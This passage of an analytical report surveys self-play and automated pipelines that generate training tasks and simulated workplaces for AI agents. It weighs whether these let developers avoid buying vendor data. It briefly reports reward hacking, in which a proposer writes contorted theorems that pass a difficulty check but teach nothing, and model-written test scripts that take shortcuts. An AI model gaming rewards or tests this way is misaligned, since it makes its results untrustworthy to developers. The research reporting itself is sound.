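The gap between self-play and training on human-labelled problems is smaller for R-Zero. The 4B model averages 50.6 across the seven maths scores after training on human-labelled problems, 49.9 after self-play and 51.0 after training on a mixture. Self-play followed by training on human-labelled problems worked better still, scoring 2.35 points higher than human-labelled problems alone. A developer with these results might reasonably generate problems and also keep buying human-labelled ones.

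Training the proposer is also not always essential. On the 8B model, questions from an untrained proposer produced about two thirds of R-Zero's gain. In Absolute Zero, training only the solver lowered the score by 1.4 points, from 46.8.

### What happens over repeated rounds

R-Zero improved for three rounds at most, although more rounds should produce better models if the solver and proposer keep improving each other. Huang and colleagues followed the 4B model for four rounds and used Google's Gemini to check how many of the official answers were correct. They also tried a version in which one model played both roles.

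| Round | Maths score, two models | True answers | Maths score, one model | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1 | 71% | 47.3 | 63% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56% | 47.0 | 47% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 49% | 45.6 | 33% |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42% | 43.9 | 34% |

A separate check of 200 questions per round, with GPT-4o as the judge, found higher label accuracy but the same decline, from 79% to 69% to 63%. The proposer did produce harder questions, as intended. The solver from the first round scored 59% on that round's questions and 47% on the third round's. But a vote is least reliable on hard questions, which the reward encourages. Chengsong Huang, the lead author, told VentureBeat that the work was a proof of concept and that this was a fundamental problem for the approach.

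Wrong labels can't be the whole explanation for the collapse. The 4B model was still improving in round three, when about half its labels were correct. A 0.6B model began to decline after the first round, when about 71% of its labels were correct. If wrong labels alone caused the collapse, the 0.6B model should have lasted longer.

### Why self-play stalls

Another cause is that the problems become too alike. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) tracked R-Zero's questions during training and found that they became less varied and longer. The extra words made the questions look harder and more varied than they were. A small amount of human-made material kept both length and variety stable.

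R-Zero's repetition penalty was meant to prevent this, but *R-Diverse* (2026) identifies two gaps in it. The penalty compares questions only within one batch, so the proposer can repeat an old theme in a later batch. It also compares wording, so the proposer can generate differently worded questions that require the same reasoning without being penalized.

Even when every answer can be checked, invented problems may teach the solver little. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, worked in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof. They gave a 7B model 3,323 theorems to prove and had a proposer write easier, related theorems as practice. When the proposer's reward depended only on difficulty, it learned to write long, contorted theorems. More than 80% of them ended in a chain of alternatives joined by "or", compared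 with under 10% of the original theorems. This was reward hacking by the proposer, because its theorems had the right pass rate but didn't help the solver prove the originals.

Bailey and colleagues added a third copy of the model, the Guide, to score each invented theorem for clarity and for relevance to a theorem that the solver had not yet proved. After 200 rounds, the 7B model had proved more of the 3,323 theorems than a 671B model did with four attempts at each. This is strong evidence that self-play can run for much longer than R-Zero did. But the Guide explains only part of this result. They project that the model would eventually prove 67.1% of the theorems with the Guide and 65.5% without it. When the proposer never saw the unproved theorems and worked without the Guide, self-play did no better than ordinary RL. The supply of worthwhile target theorems, most of which came from an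 existing collection of maths problems, seems to have mattered more than the Guide.

A solver can also become too consistent for the proposer to learn from. With one common training method, Bailey and colleagues' solver came to a point where it nearly always passed or nearly always failed a given problem. The proposer gets no reward in either case, so it stopped learning.

*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure directly how much a model could learn from its own problems. The measure adds up how much better the model predicts each piece of data after training on it than on first sight. Trivial problems score low because the model can already predict them, and random noise scores low because training doesn't help. When Liu, Qi and colleagues repeated the Absolute Zero set-up, learnable information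 fluctuated instead of rising, the solver got worse, and the proposer's problems fell into a few patterns. The measure is new and, as they acknowledge, few others have tested it. But the result gives reason to doubt that Absolute Zero would keep improving indefinitely, even though Zhao and colleagues saw their 7B and 14B models improve beyond 200 training steps on tests close to the training puzzles.

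Liu and colleagues argue that a closed loop can only rearrange what is already in the model's weights, so lasting progress needs new material from outside. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, are more optimistic about mathematics. They treat theorems as points in a network and prove that a proposer taking random steps between neighbours can make the set of proved theorems grow exponentially if the network is well connected. However, office work lacks the unlimited supply of true statements and the perfect checker that formal mathematics has.

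*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites a finding that self-improvement can raise a model's success rate on a single try while its answers become less varied and it performs worse on unfamiliar problems. An agent that meets unexpected errors would need that variety.

### From single answers to tools

Several teams have extended self-play to models that use tools. *Agent0* (2025) uses a loop much like R-Zero's but lets the solver pause several times during an answer to run Python and read the result. A majority vote still decides which answer counts as correct, and the score for the final answer applies to every step that led to it.

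*Dr. Zero* (2026) does something similar for web-style research. The proposer writes questions that require different numbers of linked facts, and the solver learns to search for the answers. No human writes the questions, but the search system and its documents come from outside the model. Liu and colleagues note that Dr. Zero's performance, like R-Zero's, peaked early and then declined.

In *Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026), the proposer also invents the tools. It writes a user's request, a menu of tools with their parameters, and the correct call or calls to those tools. Simple checks confirm that the chosen tool is on the menu, that the call includes every required parameter and that the values appear in the request. The proposer receives the full difficulty reward when the solver succeeds between 25% and 75% of the time, and the reward decreases gradually outside that range.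 By the third round, the proposer had written a request for a flight and a hotel with five constraints in total. The request needed two calls, and the hotel booking couldn't begin before the flight landed.

But these tools exist only as descriptions. The solver writes out the calls, and a program compares them with the proposer's answer. No booking system runs, so the solver never has to read a result, handle a full flight or recover from an error. Tool-R0 trains a model to write correct tool calls, which is a useful but small part of being an agent.

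Within those limits, the gains were large for the smallest models. A 1.5B Qwen model's average score on five tool-calling benchmarks rose from 24.9 to 47.8, while a 3B model's rose only from 44.0 to 48.5. The 1.5B model scored between 43.6 and 46.1 when trained instead on each of four curated datasets, which had 4,000 to 210,000 examples. The narrow lead over these datasets depends on one benchmark, SealTool. On the other four benchmarks, training on the best curated dataset gave an average score about one point higher.

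The smaller models again stopped improving after about three rounds, though the 3B model was still improving after five. Using one set of weights for both roles cut the 1.5B model's score from 47.8 to 30.4. Sharing weights also hurt R-Zero's performance, but Absolute Zero works with shared weights, possibly because Python determines the answers, so the proposer's errors can't corrupt them.

### What "zero data" leaves out

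All of these systems need a pretrained model, which has already learned from human writing and code. The result depends largely on which model is used. Absolute Zero added 10.2 points to a 7B Qwen model specialised for code and 3.2 points to an 8B Llama model. Self-play may partly be drawing out abilities that the Qwen models already had.

People also wrote the Python interpreter and the rules about which programs it accepts, and they chose the three kinds of puzzle. The general-purpose 7B model scored 46.8 with all three kinds and 43.3 with deduction problems alone, a bigger difference than training the proposer made. In R-Zero, the researchers instructed the proposer to act as an expert setter of competition maths and to aim for problems that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve. The Tool-R0 team specified the subject areas, the number of tools and the number of calls.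 Bailey and colleagues read through the theorems from a long trial run and rewrote the Guide's instructions whenever they spotted a new flaw.

R-Zero's published scores come from the third round, just before the 4B model got worse. The proposer's and solver's rewards would be a poor guide to when to stop training, because a wrong answer that wins the vote gets the same reward as a right one. To notice the decline, a developer needs a test set of trustworthy problems from another source.

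Little of this requires a vendor, which is important for a monitor. Anyone can download a Qwen model, Python is free, the benchmarks are mostly public, and a few researchers can write the instructions. "Zero data" exaggerates these systems' independence from human input, but it fairly describes how many practice problems their developers would have to buy. The developers need computing power instead. R-Zero's solver writes 80,000 answers per round to select its training questions, before any of its own training begins.

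### How much this tells us about agents

In self-play, a model can write useful practice problems when something else can easily check the answers. Agent training requires more, and Bailey and colleagues note that a proposer would generally have to create an entire Markov decision process, including its reward function. In Lean it only has to write a theorem, because the proof checker already exists. Absolute Zero's proposer likewise writes a short program for a fixed interpreter. To replace a purchased simulated workplace, a model would have to write the office software, fill it with plausible files, set a task and write a verifier that catches false successes. Self-play on real software repositories comes closer, but its environments start from code that people wrote.

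The length of the work differs too. Absolute Zero limited each response to about 8,000 tokens, while the average attempt in the bug-fixing example reached 33,000 tokens over many turns, and early mistakes could affect everything that followed. Neither Absolute Zero nor R-Zero tested its models on work of that kind. The jump in maths scores after practice on Python puzzles makes some transfer to agent work plausible, perhaps through better planning or more careful checking, but a maths benchmark doesn't measure the size of that benefit.

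The effect of model size is also uncertain. The models that Zhao, Huang and Acikgoz and their colleagues trained had at most 14 billion weights, and several had received little training beyond pretraining, so easy gains were still available. Bailey and colleagues' model improved even though it had already been through large-scale RL, so self-play can do more than pick up those easy gains. A larger proposer might also write better problems, as Bailey and colleagues expect, but none of these experiments tests whether it would write better environments.

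These results support the second premise for short problems with reliable checkers, but support it only weakly for agent tasks. Purchases of maths and programming questions that have a single checkable answer would disappear first, because self-play replaces them most easily, but these purchases were already weak evidence of agent training. Orders for simulated workplaces would be largely unaffected.

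## Tasks made automatically from public software

Programmers have already published much of what a developer needs to train a coding agent. A public repository on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, contains a working program, its history, and often tests, which are short programs that run parts of the code and check the results. An automatic pipeline of programs and model calls can turn this material into training tasks.

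### One bug from start to finish

Imagine a small Python package that calculates parking charges. One line rounds each stay up to whole hours:

`hours = ceil(minutes / 60)`

The package has 40 tests. One checks that 61 minutes counts as two hours, and another checks that 120 minutes also counts as two.

A model first builds the package in a container. It reads the installation notes, installs the other software the code needs, and tries again when something fails. Then it runs the 40 tests, which all pass, so the container works.

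Next, the pipeline needs a bug. A model can introduce one by changing the line to `hours = minutes // 60`, which rounds down. Alternatively, the pipeline can recover a real one. If the package's developers once made this mistake and fixed it through a pull request (a proposed change that other programmers can review), the pipeline restores the code from just before the fix and keeps the fix as a reference solution.

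The 61-minute test fails with the bug in place, because the function returns 1, and passes with the fix. The other 39 tests pass both times. The pipeline therefore keeps the task. If the model had instead changed an error message that no test checks, all 40 tests would have passed before the fix, and the pipeline would have discarded the bug.

Finally, a model writes a bug report about the meter charging one hour for a 61-minute stay. The pipeline hides the 61-minute test and the project's history, where an agent could look up the answer. An agent that writes `minutes // 60 + 1` gets 61 minutes right but fails the 120-minute test, because its function returns 3 instead of 2. An agent that writes `(minutes + 59) // 60` passes every test, although its solution differs from the project's.

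### SWE-smith

*SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) made 50,137 tasks from 128 public Python repositories, mostly by planting bugs. Earlier collections with working containers had a few thousand tasks at most and often took hundreds of hours of labour, while SWE-smith took one person about 20 hours. An agent installed each repository. The person then spent about seven minutes per repository checking the installation instructions and another minute writing a program to read the test results. All the bugs in a repository shared one container.

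Some ways of making bugs worked better than others. To compare them, Yang and colleagues trained a 7B model on successful repairs of each kind of bug and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports that people have checked.

| How the bug was made | Candidates that broke a test | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| A model deliberately adds an error | 56.0% | 5.7% |
| A model rewrites a function from its description | 35.0% | 8.8% |
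| A program makes a random change | 40.2% | 8.6% |
| A model undoes a real pull request | 33.8% | 9.2% |

Asking for an error produced the most usable bugs, but they made the worst training material. The other three scores are too close to rank because each has a margin of error of almost two points.

The whole collection cost $1,360, or under three cents per task, which included bug reports for only 10,000 of the tasks. Writing reports for the rest would have added about $1,000 and brought the cost to just under five cents per task. Vendors' usual prices start at $200, more than 4,000 times as much. But this comparison overstates SWE-smith's advantage, because its typical bug involves five lines of code, while a vendor's expert may write a new problem and its tests.

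Yang and colleagues then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt thousands of the tasks and trained a 32B Qwen model to imitate 5,016 of its successful attempts. The Qwen model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 6.8% to 40.2%. Some of that gain must come from Claude's skill, so the experiment doesn't show how much a model could learn from the tasks on its own.

### An agent that plants its own bugs

In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) used RL to train a single 32B model from Meta both to plant bugs and to repair them, without a stronger model to imitate. They adapted the rewards from Absolute Zero. The model started with only a container holding a repository and its dependencies. It had to find the tests, work out how to run them, and write a program to read the results.

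To plant a bug, the model deleted code or reversed an old improvement, then weakened the tests so they no longer caught the problem. In the parking package, it might delete the rounding line and the 61-minute test. Instead of a bug report, the solver would see the deleted test and have to make it pass. An automatic check also restored each changed file separately and rejected the bug unless every restoration made at least one failing test pass. This prevented the model from padding a bug with irrelevant changes. When the solver failed, its broken repair could become a new bug.

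The model gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Throughout training, it also beat a version that used the same containers but received bug reports, tests and test commands that people had written or selected. Self-play saved the labour of preparing those materials, but it still depended on the labour behind the repositories and the containers, which were reused from an earlier Meta project. Wei and colleagues don't say how many repositories they used. Training also took a lot of computing power, with a standard run using 512 H100 chips.

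Other teams have gained less from the method. Xiao, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Socratic-SWE*, used it to raise a 9B model's score on SWE-bench Verified by 4.4 points. Their own version, which summarises the model's past failures and generates tasks that target them, raised it by 7.8. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-growth*, started from 101 real issues and gained only 1.4 points on SWE-Bench Pro. These teams used different models and training set-ups, so their results don't contradict the original ones. Liang and colleagues found a likely reason for their small gain. A pipeline can plant valid bugs for very little money and still produce few of the right difficulty. In their trial with 63 groups of four attempts, the attempts in 50 groups either all failed or all succeeded, so those groups gave the model nothing to learn from.

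### Larger collections and longer tasks

The largest collection, *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), comes from Alibaba's Qwen team. The team filtered 33.3 million pull requests down to about a million, which yielded 807,693 tasks from 52,960 repositories. The tasks use real bugs rather than planted ones, and a model wrote a script to test each fix.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that it isn't enough to check that a test script fails before the fix and passes after it. In the parking example, a script could search the file for the word `ceil`, and it would fail on the buggy code and pass on the fixed code without calculating a charge. When Claude Opus 4.5 built test scripts for 320 pull requests, about 7% of the results were shortcuts of this sort. The researchers therefore had a model inspect every script and reject those that didn't run the code.

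RL on these tasks raised a 30B Qwen model's score on a multi-language version of SWE-bench from about 32% to a peak of 42%. This gain is better evidence for the tasks themselves than SWE-smith's result, because the model learned from its own attempts. The team also used the method on its flagship model, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which scored 75.3% on SWE-bench Verified, but did not report a score without it. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes work at a similar scale outside Alibaba, with over 100,000 environments in 12 programming languages, also made from real repositories.

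A 2026 successor, *From Repositories to Training Environments*, uses much longer tasks, in which the agent has to rebuild an entire project from a written description. For each task, the original project must pass every test and an untouched workspace must pass none. The 10,159 tasks contain 2.09 million tests taken from the source projects. After a 35B Qwen model was trained on a larger model's successful attempts, its score on a benchmark of whole-project building rose from 23.8% to 46.4%, slightly above GPT-5.5's 45.1%. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 65.8% to 72.2%. The best commercial models score about 96% on that benchmark, so these experiments don't show how much the same tasks would help a frontier developer.

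Good tasks can also cost far more than SWE-smith's did. For *daVinci-Env*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) spent $891,000 building 45,320 environments from real pull requests. They spent another $576,000 having models attempt the tasks and selecting those of suitable difficulty, which left about 9,000. The total comes to about $163 per selected environment, not far below the vendors' lowest prices. But Fu and colleagues published the environments, so other developers don't have to pay to build them.

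### The Prime Intellect release

Prime Intellect, a company that offers infrastructure for training agents, has made such collections much easier to use. Its *Scaling Agentic RL*, from July 2026, announced more than 365,000 tasks from 23 collections. About 198,000 involve software engineering, 28,600 other command-line work, and 137,600 web research. Most of the tasks were already public, including SWE-smith's and many of Fu and colleagues'. The company added a common interface and about 135,000 ready-made containers. It used one of the collections to train an openly available model, GLM-4.5-Air, in two days on six servers.

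Many public tasks were broken. Prime Intellect ran each task's tests on the unrepaired code and dropped the task if they passed. It also ran the tests with the reference fix applied, retrying failures up to ten times in some collections, and dropped tasks that still failed or gave inconsistent results. The table shows what was left of five training collections.

| Collection | Before | After | Share kept |
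|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 4,578 | 4,522 | 99% |
| SWE-Lego | 4,432 | 4,323 | 98% |
| Scale-SWE | 20,181 | 17,202 | 85% |
| Multi-SWE | 4,703 | 2,232 | 47% |
| SWE-rebench V2 | 32,079 | 6,275 | 20% |

Together, these collections shrank from 65,973 tasks to 34,554. The headline total still counts all 32,079 tasks from SWE-rebench V2, and some other collections have not gone through the same checks, so the number of working tasks is probably well below 365,000. Some of the dropped tasks may be repairable, since Prime Intellect removed whole programming languages from SWE-rebench V2 because their containers were broken. But its checks can't find tests that reject correct fixes, for example because they require the original author's exact error message.

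Even the 34,554 tasks are about 18 times as many as Mercor's specialists prepared for the Qwen model. Any developer can download them without contacting a vendor.

### Human work without a sale

All of these tasks depend on extensive work by human programmers, who wrote the code, reported and fixed the bugs, and wrote most of the tests. Wei and colleagues argue that self-play needs this foundation. A model that practises only with a Python interpreter, as Absolute Zero's does, could learn everything about Python but little about what real software contains. They also show that a proposer could earn the highest reward without teaching the solver anything, by writing a test that passes at random just often enough. One of their remedies is to base the proposer's problems on large and varied collections of real code. Yang and colleagues' results also suggest that variety matters, because their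 models improved when the same number of training examples came from more repositories.

The thousand tasks that Surge AI's experts wrote and the 50,137 in SWE-smith both rely on human programmers, but only Surge's would appear in a customer's payments. The programmers whose work SWE-smith uses published it for free, so a developer can use it without buying anything. Evidence that agents still need human-made material therefore doesn't show that their developers still have to buy it. Purchased tasks aren't always human-made either, since a vendor can sell tasks that a model wrote.

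Free public material can supply demonstrations as well as tasks. In *Immersion in the GitHub Universe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models write tests for repositories that lacked good ones, and made 100,000 tasks from projects whose licences allow broad reuse. *AgentLogs* (2026) describes a public dataset of 363,624 tasks that coding agents worked on in public repositories, with a record of each step. A developer could use the records of successful tasks much like purchased demonstrations.

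A small organisation secretly training a coding agent could therefore do without vendors, and a monitor that watched only payments would probably miss it. Large developers that don't need to hide still mix free and purchased tasks. The task pool in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, for example, drew on seven open collections as well as vendors. Alibaba built the 800,000 tasks in SWE-Universe but apparently still wanted better ones, since ChinaTalk linked the company to purchases of software-engineering environments from Mercor.

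### Which other fields have such material

People publish finished software, anyone can run it, and it often comes with tests. Most other fields lack at least one of these advantages. Formal mathematics is the closest match to software, since Lean's proof checker can test any proof of a public theorem.

| Field | Public material | Ready-made check |
|---|---|---|
| Formal mathematics | Theorems and proofs in Lean | The proof checker |
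| Computational research | Code and data published with papers | Sometimes tests, otherwise the published results |
| Command-line work | Questions and answers on programming forums | Usually none, so a model writes the tests |
| Web research | Websites and scientific papers | A known answer, which a model usually has to compare with the agent's |
| Law and medicine | Court rulings, guidelines, case reports | None for most tasks |
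| Office work | Manuals, templates, a few real records | None for most tasks |

Research code is a promising source of tasks but is hard to get running. *EnvAgent* (2026) describes a system that built containers for an average of 43.5 out of 54 software repositories and research projects, while the general coding agents Codex and Claude Code built 23.5. For web research, Prime Intellect's collections include almost 60,000 questions about biomedical papers, but a model has to judge the answers.

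The pipeline in *From Repositories to Training Environments* excludes software projects that need outside services, a graphical interface or special hardware. Simulated workplaces usually need a graphical interface and several connected services, so public repositories are least useful for replacing the purchases that most strongly suggest agent development. A company's invoices, emails and customer records are also private, and they don't come with a test of whether an employee handled them correctly. To train an agent for office work, a developer has to buy a simulated workplace, pay its own staff to build one, or have a model write it.

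## Simulated tools and workplaces written by models

Public repositories can supply working code and tests, but they contain very few shops, clinics or sales offices where an agent could practise. A language model can write such a business, including its records, its software and the test of whether the agent did its job. Wang, Xu and colleagues used this approach to build what they believe is the largest public collection of its kind, described in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Their pipeline, Agent World Model, began with the names of 100 popular websites and produced 1,000 simulated services with ten tasks each. The team came from the University of North Carolina and Snowflake, a data-software company.

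### From an online shop to a scored refund

The pipeline starts with what users want and writes the software afterwards. An invented shop can show how each step leads to the next.

A model first turns the website names into descriptions of new services, such as a shop where customers place orders, track deliveries and request refunds. A second model call rejects services that people use mainly for their content, because a model can invent a believable list of orders but not a newspaper's archive. The pipeline also removes near-duplicates and limits the number of services in common categories, such as shops.

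The model then writes ten tasks for each service. One task for the shop might be "Refund the kettle in order 1042 to the card I paid with." Each task must contain every detail the agent needs, and the agent must be able to complete it by calling tools instead of clicking on a page. The customer has already logged in.

These tasks determine what goes into the database. The model creates only the tables they require. The refund task needs tables for orders, items, payments and refunds. The model then adds sample records. The customer needs an order numbered 1042 with a $30 kettle, and perhaps a $45 toaster so that the agent has to choose the right item.

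The model first writes a specification of what each tool, such as `get_order` or `create_refund`, accepts and returns, and then writes the Python code behind it. In early trials without a specification, the tools in large environments often didn't fit together. The agent reaches the tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to software. When it calls `create_refund`, the code adds a row to the refunds table and returns a confirmation. The shop is a program and a database file, so a developer can give every attempt a fresh copy. Wang and colleagues launched 1,024 copies for each training step.

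The last component is a checking program for each task, which compares the database before and after the attempt. For the kettle, it would check for one new refund of $30 to the original card and no refund for the toaster. If an agent refunded the whole order, the database would show it, whatever the agent's closing message said. OpenAI's GPT-5 then makes the final decision using the program's result and a record of the agent's actions. A completed task scores 1, a partly completed one scores 0.1 and a failure scores 0.

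Automatic repair runs throughout this process. For example, if the code looks for a column named `refund_amount` but the column is actually named `amount`, the program crashes. A model then summarises the error, and the generating model uses the summary to try again, up to five times. This catches crashes but not bad logic, because the finished program only has to start up, respond and list its tools. A program whose `create_refund` function sends money to the wrong card could still pass.

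### Cheap software with many bugs

At the prices Wang and colleagues report, generating the whole collection cost roughly $570 to $770, depending on whether their figure for writing the checks covers 100 environments or 100 tasks. Vendors charge more than either amount for one of their more expensive tasks.

The average service in Agent World Model has 35 tools, 18 or 19 database tables and nearly 2,000 lines of code. It has only about 129 records, whereas a real shop might have thousands of orders for an agent to search. The collection includes versions of Gmail and Salesforce, which vendors also copy. But the vendors reproduce the screens as well, while an agent in Agent World Model never sees a screen.

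GPT-5.1 found at least one bug in 74 of 100 sampled environments, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 found at least one in 83. The two models classified 14.0% and 11.5% of the tasks, respectively, as blocked by bugs. Many of the other bugs probably did little harm, since 44% of the bugs involved unusual inputs that the code didn't handle, and only about 4% of attempts during training ran into an environment error.

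The choice of model affects the quality of the generated environments more than their variety. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced code that ran in 99% of cases, compared with 87% for GPT-5 and 77% for Qwen3.5-122B, which anyone can download. Every sampled Qwen environment had bugs, with an average of 3.8 each. A developer willing to accept or repair more faults could therefore generate a usable collection on its own computers, without paying another company even for access to a model.

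### What the agents learned

Wang and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on 526 of the environments and tested them on three benchmarks that were not used to generate the tasks.

| Benchmark | What it tests | 4B model | 8B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCLv3 | Choosing tools and writing correct calls | 54.9 → 64.5 | 53.8 → 65.9 | 61.3 → 70.2 |
| τ²-bench | Serving a simulated customer in conversation | 15.8 → 22.6 | 26.4 → 33.5 | 36.7 → 39.0 |
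| MCP-Universe | Using real tool servers | 6.2 → 6.7 | 6.7 → 11.2 | 8.4 → 12.3 |

All nine scores rose, but the largest gains came on short tasks. On BFCLv3, the 8B model improved by 26.7 points on tasks that needed the fewest tool calls and by 1.1 points on those that needed the most. Its score on multi-turn conversations rose only from 43.9 to 45.0, and the 4B model's score fell slightly. An agent must work over many steps, so these smaller numbers are more relevant than the headline gain of 12 points. The τ²-bench results are more encouraging, with gains of 4.5 points on the hardest tasks and 9.3 on the easiest.

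MCP-Universe is the closest of the three to real work, because the agent uses live services for maps, financial data and web browsing. Judging from the percentages, the test had roughly 180 tasks. The 8B model solved about 12 of them before training and 20 afterwards, while the 4B model solved only one more task after training. The best model failed about seven tasks in eight, even though Wang and colleagues had removed the tasks that required a graphical program or a login to GitHub or Notion.

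Wang and colleagues got better results by training on more environments. Training on only ten made the 4B model much worse, probably because it adapted too closely to them. It improved substantially with 100 environments and further with 526. The team lacked the computing power to use all 1,000, so the results don't show where the gains would level off.

Li and colleagues' survey of agent environments distinguishes those written as code from those in which a neural network produces the software's responses. To compare the two, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5 make up the result of every tool call, using the same tasks and tools as the code environments. The 8B model trained on these simulated results scored 52.5 on BFCLv3, slightly below its score before training. The 14B model scored 67.7, which was 2.5 points below the version trained in the code environments. Code is still more attractive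 for large training runs because a simulated response requires a model call at every step and may contradict an earlier one.

### Other starting points and harder tasks

Other pipelines start from more than a list of names and have more deliberate ways of making tasks difficult.

*AutoForge* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, begins with documentation for a set of tools. A model works out which tools produce information that another tool needs, and the pipeline follows these links to make sequences of tools. It merges sequences and inserts reasoning steps, such as adding up the prices that an earlier tool returned. A model then writes a task that requires the whole merged sequence. The pipeline runs the sequence to find the correct final state of the database, and an agent succeeds only if it leaves the database in that state.

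AutoForge used only ten environments, with 1,078 tasks. After training, a 30B Qwen model's score on the telecom section of τ²-bench rose from 26.3 to 76.3, and its retail score rose from 58.8 to 74.8. These gains did not come from the environments alone, since the model first learned to imitate correct attempts and then trained with a modified RL algorithm. The telecom score also depends heavily on which model simulates the customer. The same agent scored 90.4 when Cai and colleagues used a stronger one.

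Training on ten environments helped here, but it made Wang and colleagues' 4B model worse. One likely reason is that AutoForge had about 108 tasks per environment, while the Agent World Model training set had about six. The models and training methods also differed. The number of environments is therefore a poor measure of how much training material a developer has.

*ASTRA* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese property company Beike, turns a question into an environment. A model splits the question into smaller ones that depend on each other and writes a Python tool for each. The pipeline keeps a tool only if running it returns the right answer. The team can make tasks harder by requiring more linked steps and adding irrelevant tools, some of which closely resemble the right ones. The reward rises with the number of smaller questions the agent answers and falls with unnecessary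 tool calls.

ASTRA raised a 14B model's score on the multi-turn section of BFCLv3 from 44.5 to 58.1, while Agent World Model had little effect on smaller models in that section. The first four points of ASTRA's gain came from imitating worked examples and the rest from RL. This is good evidence that generated environments can improve performance in longer interactions. But ASTRA's RL environments are much simpler than a workplace. The agent succeeds by finding answers, so it gets little practice at changing records, where a mistake could affect everything that follows.

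*TRACE* (Kang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) builds training environments from an agent's mistakes. The agent attempts tasks in an existing environment, and a model compares the successes with the failures to identify missing skills. The pipeline keeps a skill if it is missing in at least 10% of failures and its absence is at least 20 percentage points more common in failures than in successes. For customer service, this produced four skills, including checking that a change is allowed before making it. A model then writes a separate environment for practising each skill, with a generator that can produce a new case from any random number.

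These four environments raised a 30B Qwen model's score on the airline and retail sections of τ²-bench from 32.9% to 48.2%. Three more environments, for coding skills, raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 26% to 41%. The customer-service result needs a qualification because the pipeline identified the missing skills from attempts in the benchmark's own environment. For coding, the team avoided this problem by using SWE-smith tasks, which are separate from the test.

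*AutoGym*, by Amazon researchers Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin (2026), writes the solution before the task. In one example, a purchasing manager asks whether his Asia-Pacific suppliers are "actually hitting the mark this quarter". The agent has to work out that the mark is a 90% target for on-time delivery, find 96 deliveries spread over two pages of results, and calculate that 78 of them, or 81.25%, arrived on time. The records also contain an 85% target for something else and deliveries that look relevant but belong to another region.

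The pipeline has separate settings for how vague the request is, how many sources the agent must combine and how many distractions the records contain. With these settings turned up, 39% of the tasks generated by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 were hard for the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 (an average score below 0.3). It can be much easier for a model to hide an answer it already has than to find one, so a developer doesn't need a generator more capable than the agent it wants to train.

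The table compares the five pipelines. In each case people also wrote the prompts, which can run to several pages.

| Pipeline | Seed material | Human steps | Environments | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent World Model | 100 website names | Choosing the seed list | 1,000, of which 526 used in training | 8B model on BFCLv3: 53.8 → 65.9 |
| *AutoForge* | Tool documentation | Supplying the documents | 10 | 30B model on τ²-bench telecom: 26.3 → 76.3 |
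| *ASTRA* | Tool documentation, questions and reference texts | Supplying the sources | One per question | 14B model on BFCLv3 multi-turn: 44.5 → 58.1 |
| *TRACE* | An agent's attempts in an existing environment | Supplying that environment | 4 for customer service, 3 for coding | 30B model on τ²-bench: 32.9 → 48.2 |
| *AutoGym* | A description of the field and a list of tools, or earlier attempts | Inspecting every task kept in the main test | 577 tasks in the main test, each with its own database | Difficulty: up to 39% of tasks hard for Claude Opus 4.6 |

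AutoGym has the most human involvement and the least evidence from training. Human inspectors checked that each answer was reachable, that the distractions didn't make the task impossible and that the verifier matched the request. The pipeline also used internal documents to make the details realistic, and a small organisation might not have a similar collection. Generation cost about $2 to $4 per task, a tiny fraction of vendors' prices, although human inspection may cost extra. The team's only training run used an 8B model and 600 instruction-following tasks, so it provides little evidence about agents.

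### When half the tasks are impossible

None of the environments in the table gives the agent a web page to click through. Generated websites are closer to the replicas that vendors sell, but more can go wrong with them. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 500 model-written websites and found an average of 12.4 defects per site. Only 48.6% of the tasks were possible to complete.

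The pages of a generated website could each look fine even if the site as a whole did not work. A shop might have a refund policy page and a convincing list of orders, but no button for requesting a refund. The most common defects were unsuitable content, such as placeholder text, and broken structure, such as dead links. Missing buttons and missing steps were less common but more likely to make a task impossible, so the number of bugs would be a poor guide to whether a website was fit for training.

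Zhang and colleagues' pipeline converted each website into a structured list of pages, links, database records and permitted changes. Ordinary programs checked for faults such as unreachable pages, and models checked for subtler ones, such as a product with different prices on different pages. The pipeline then repaired the faults in order of importance, starting with those that caused others. It stopped when no critical fault remained and every task could be completed in at least one way. The share of feasible tasks rose to 94.8%.

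Agents trained on the verified websites performed better and transferred more successfully to three established web benchmarks, WebArena, WebShop and MiniWoB++. The damage from an impossible task depends partly on the training method. Under GRPO, it only wastes computing power, because every attempt fails. Zhang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older method that compares each result with a learned prediction of the score. If the prediction is too high because the task looks feasible, sensible actions seem worse than expected, and training makes them less likely.

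Agent World Model had fewer blocked tasks even before any thorough repair, though the two studies measured them differently. Writing the tasks first and running the code during generation probably helped. It also had no pages or buttons that could fail, so its low cost is not a reliable guide to the cost of generating a full visual workplace.

### What companies have disclosed

Much of this work comes from companies that also develop or sell AI models. It shows that they can generate environments, but it is weaker evidence of what they use for their main products.

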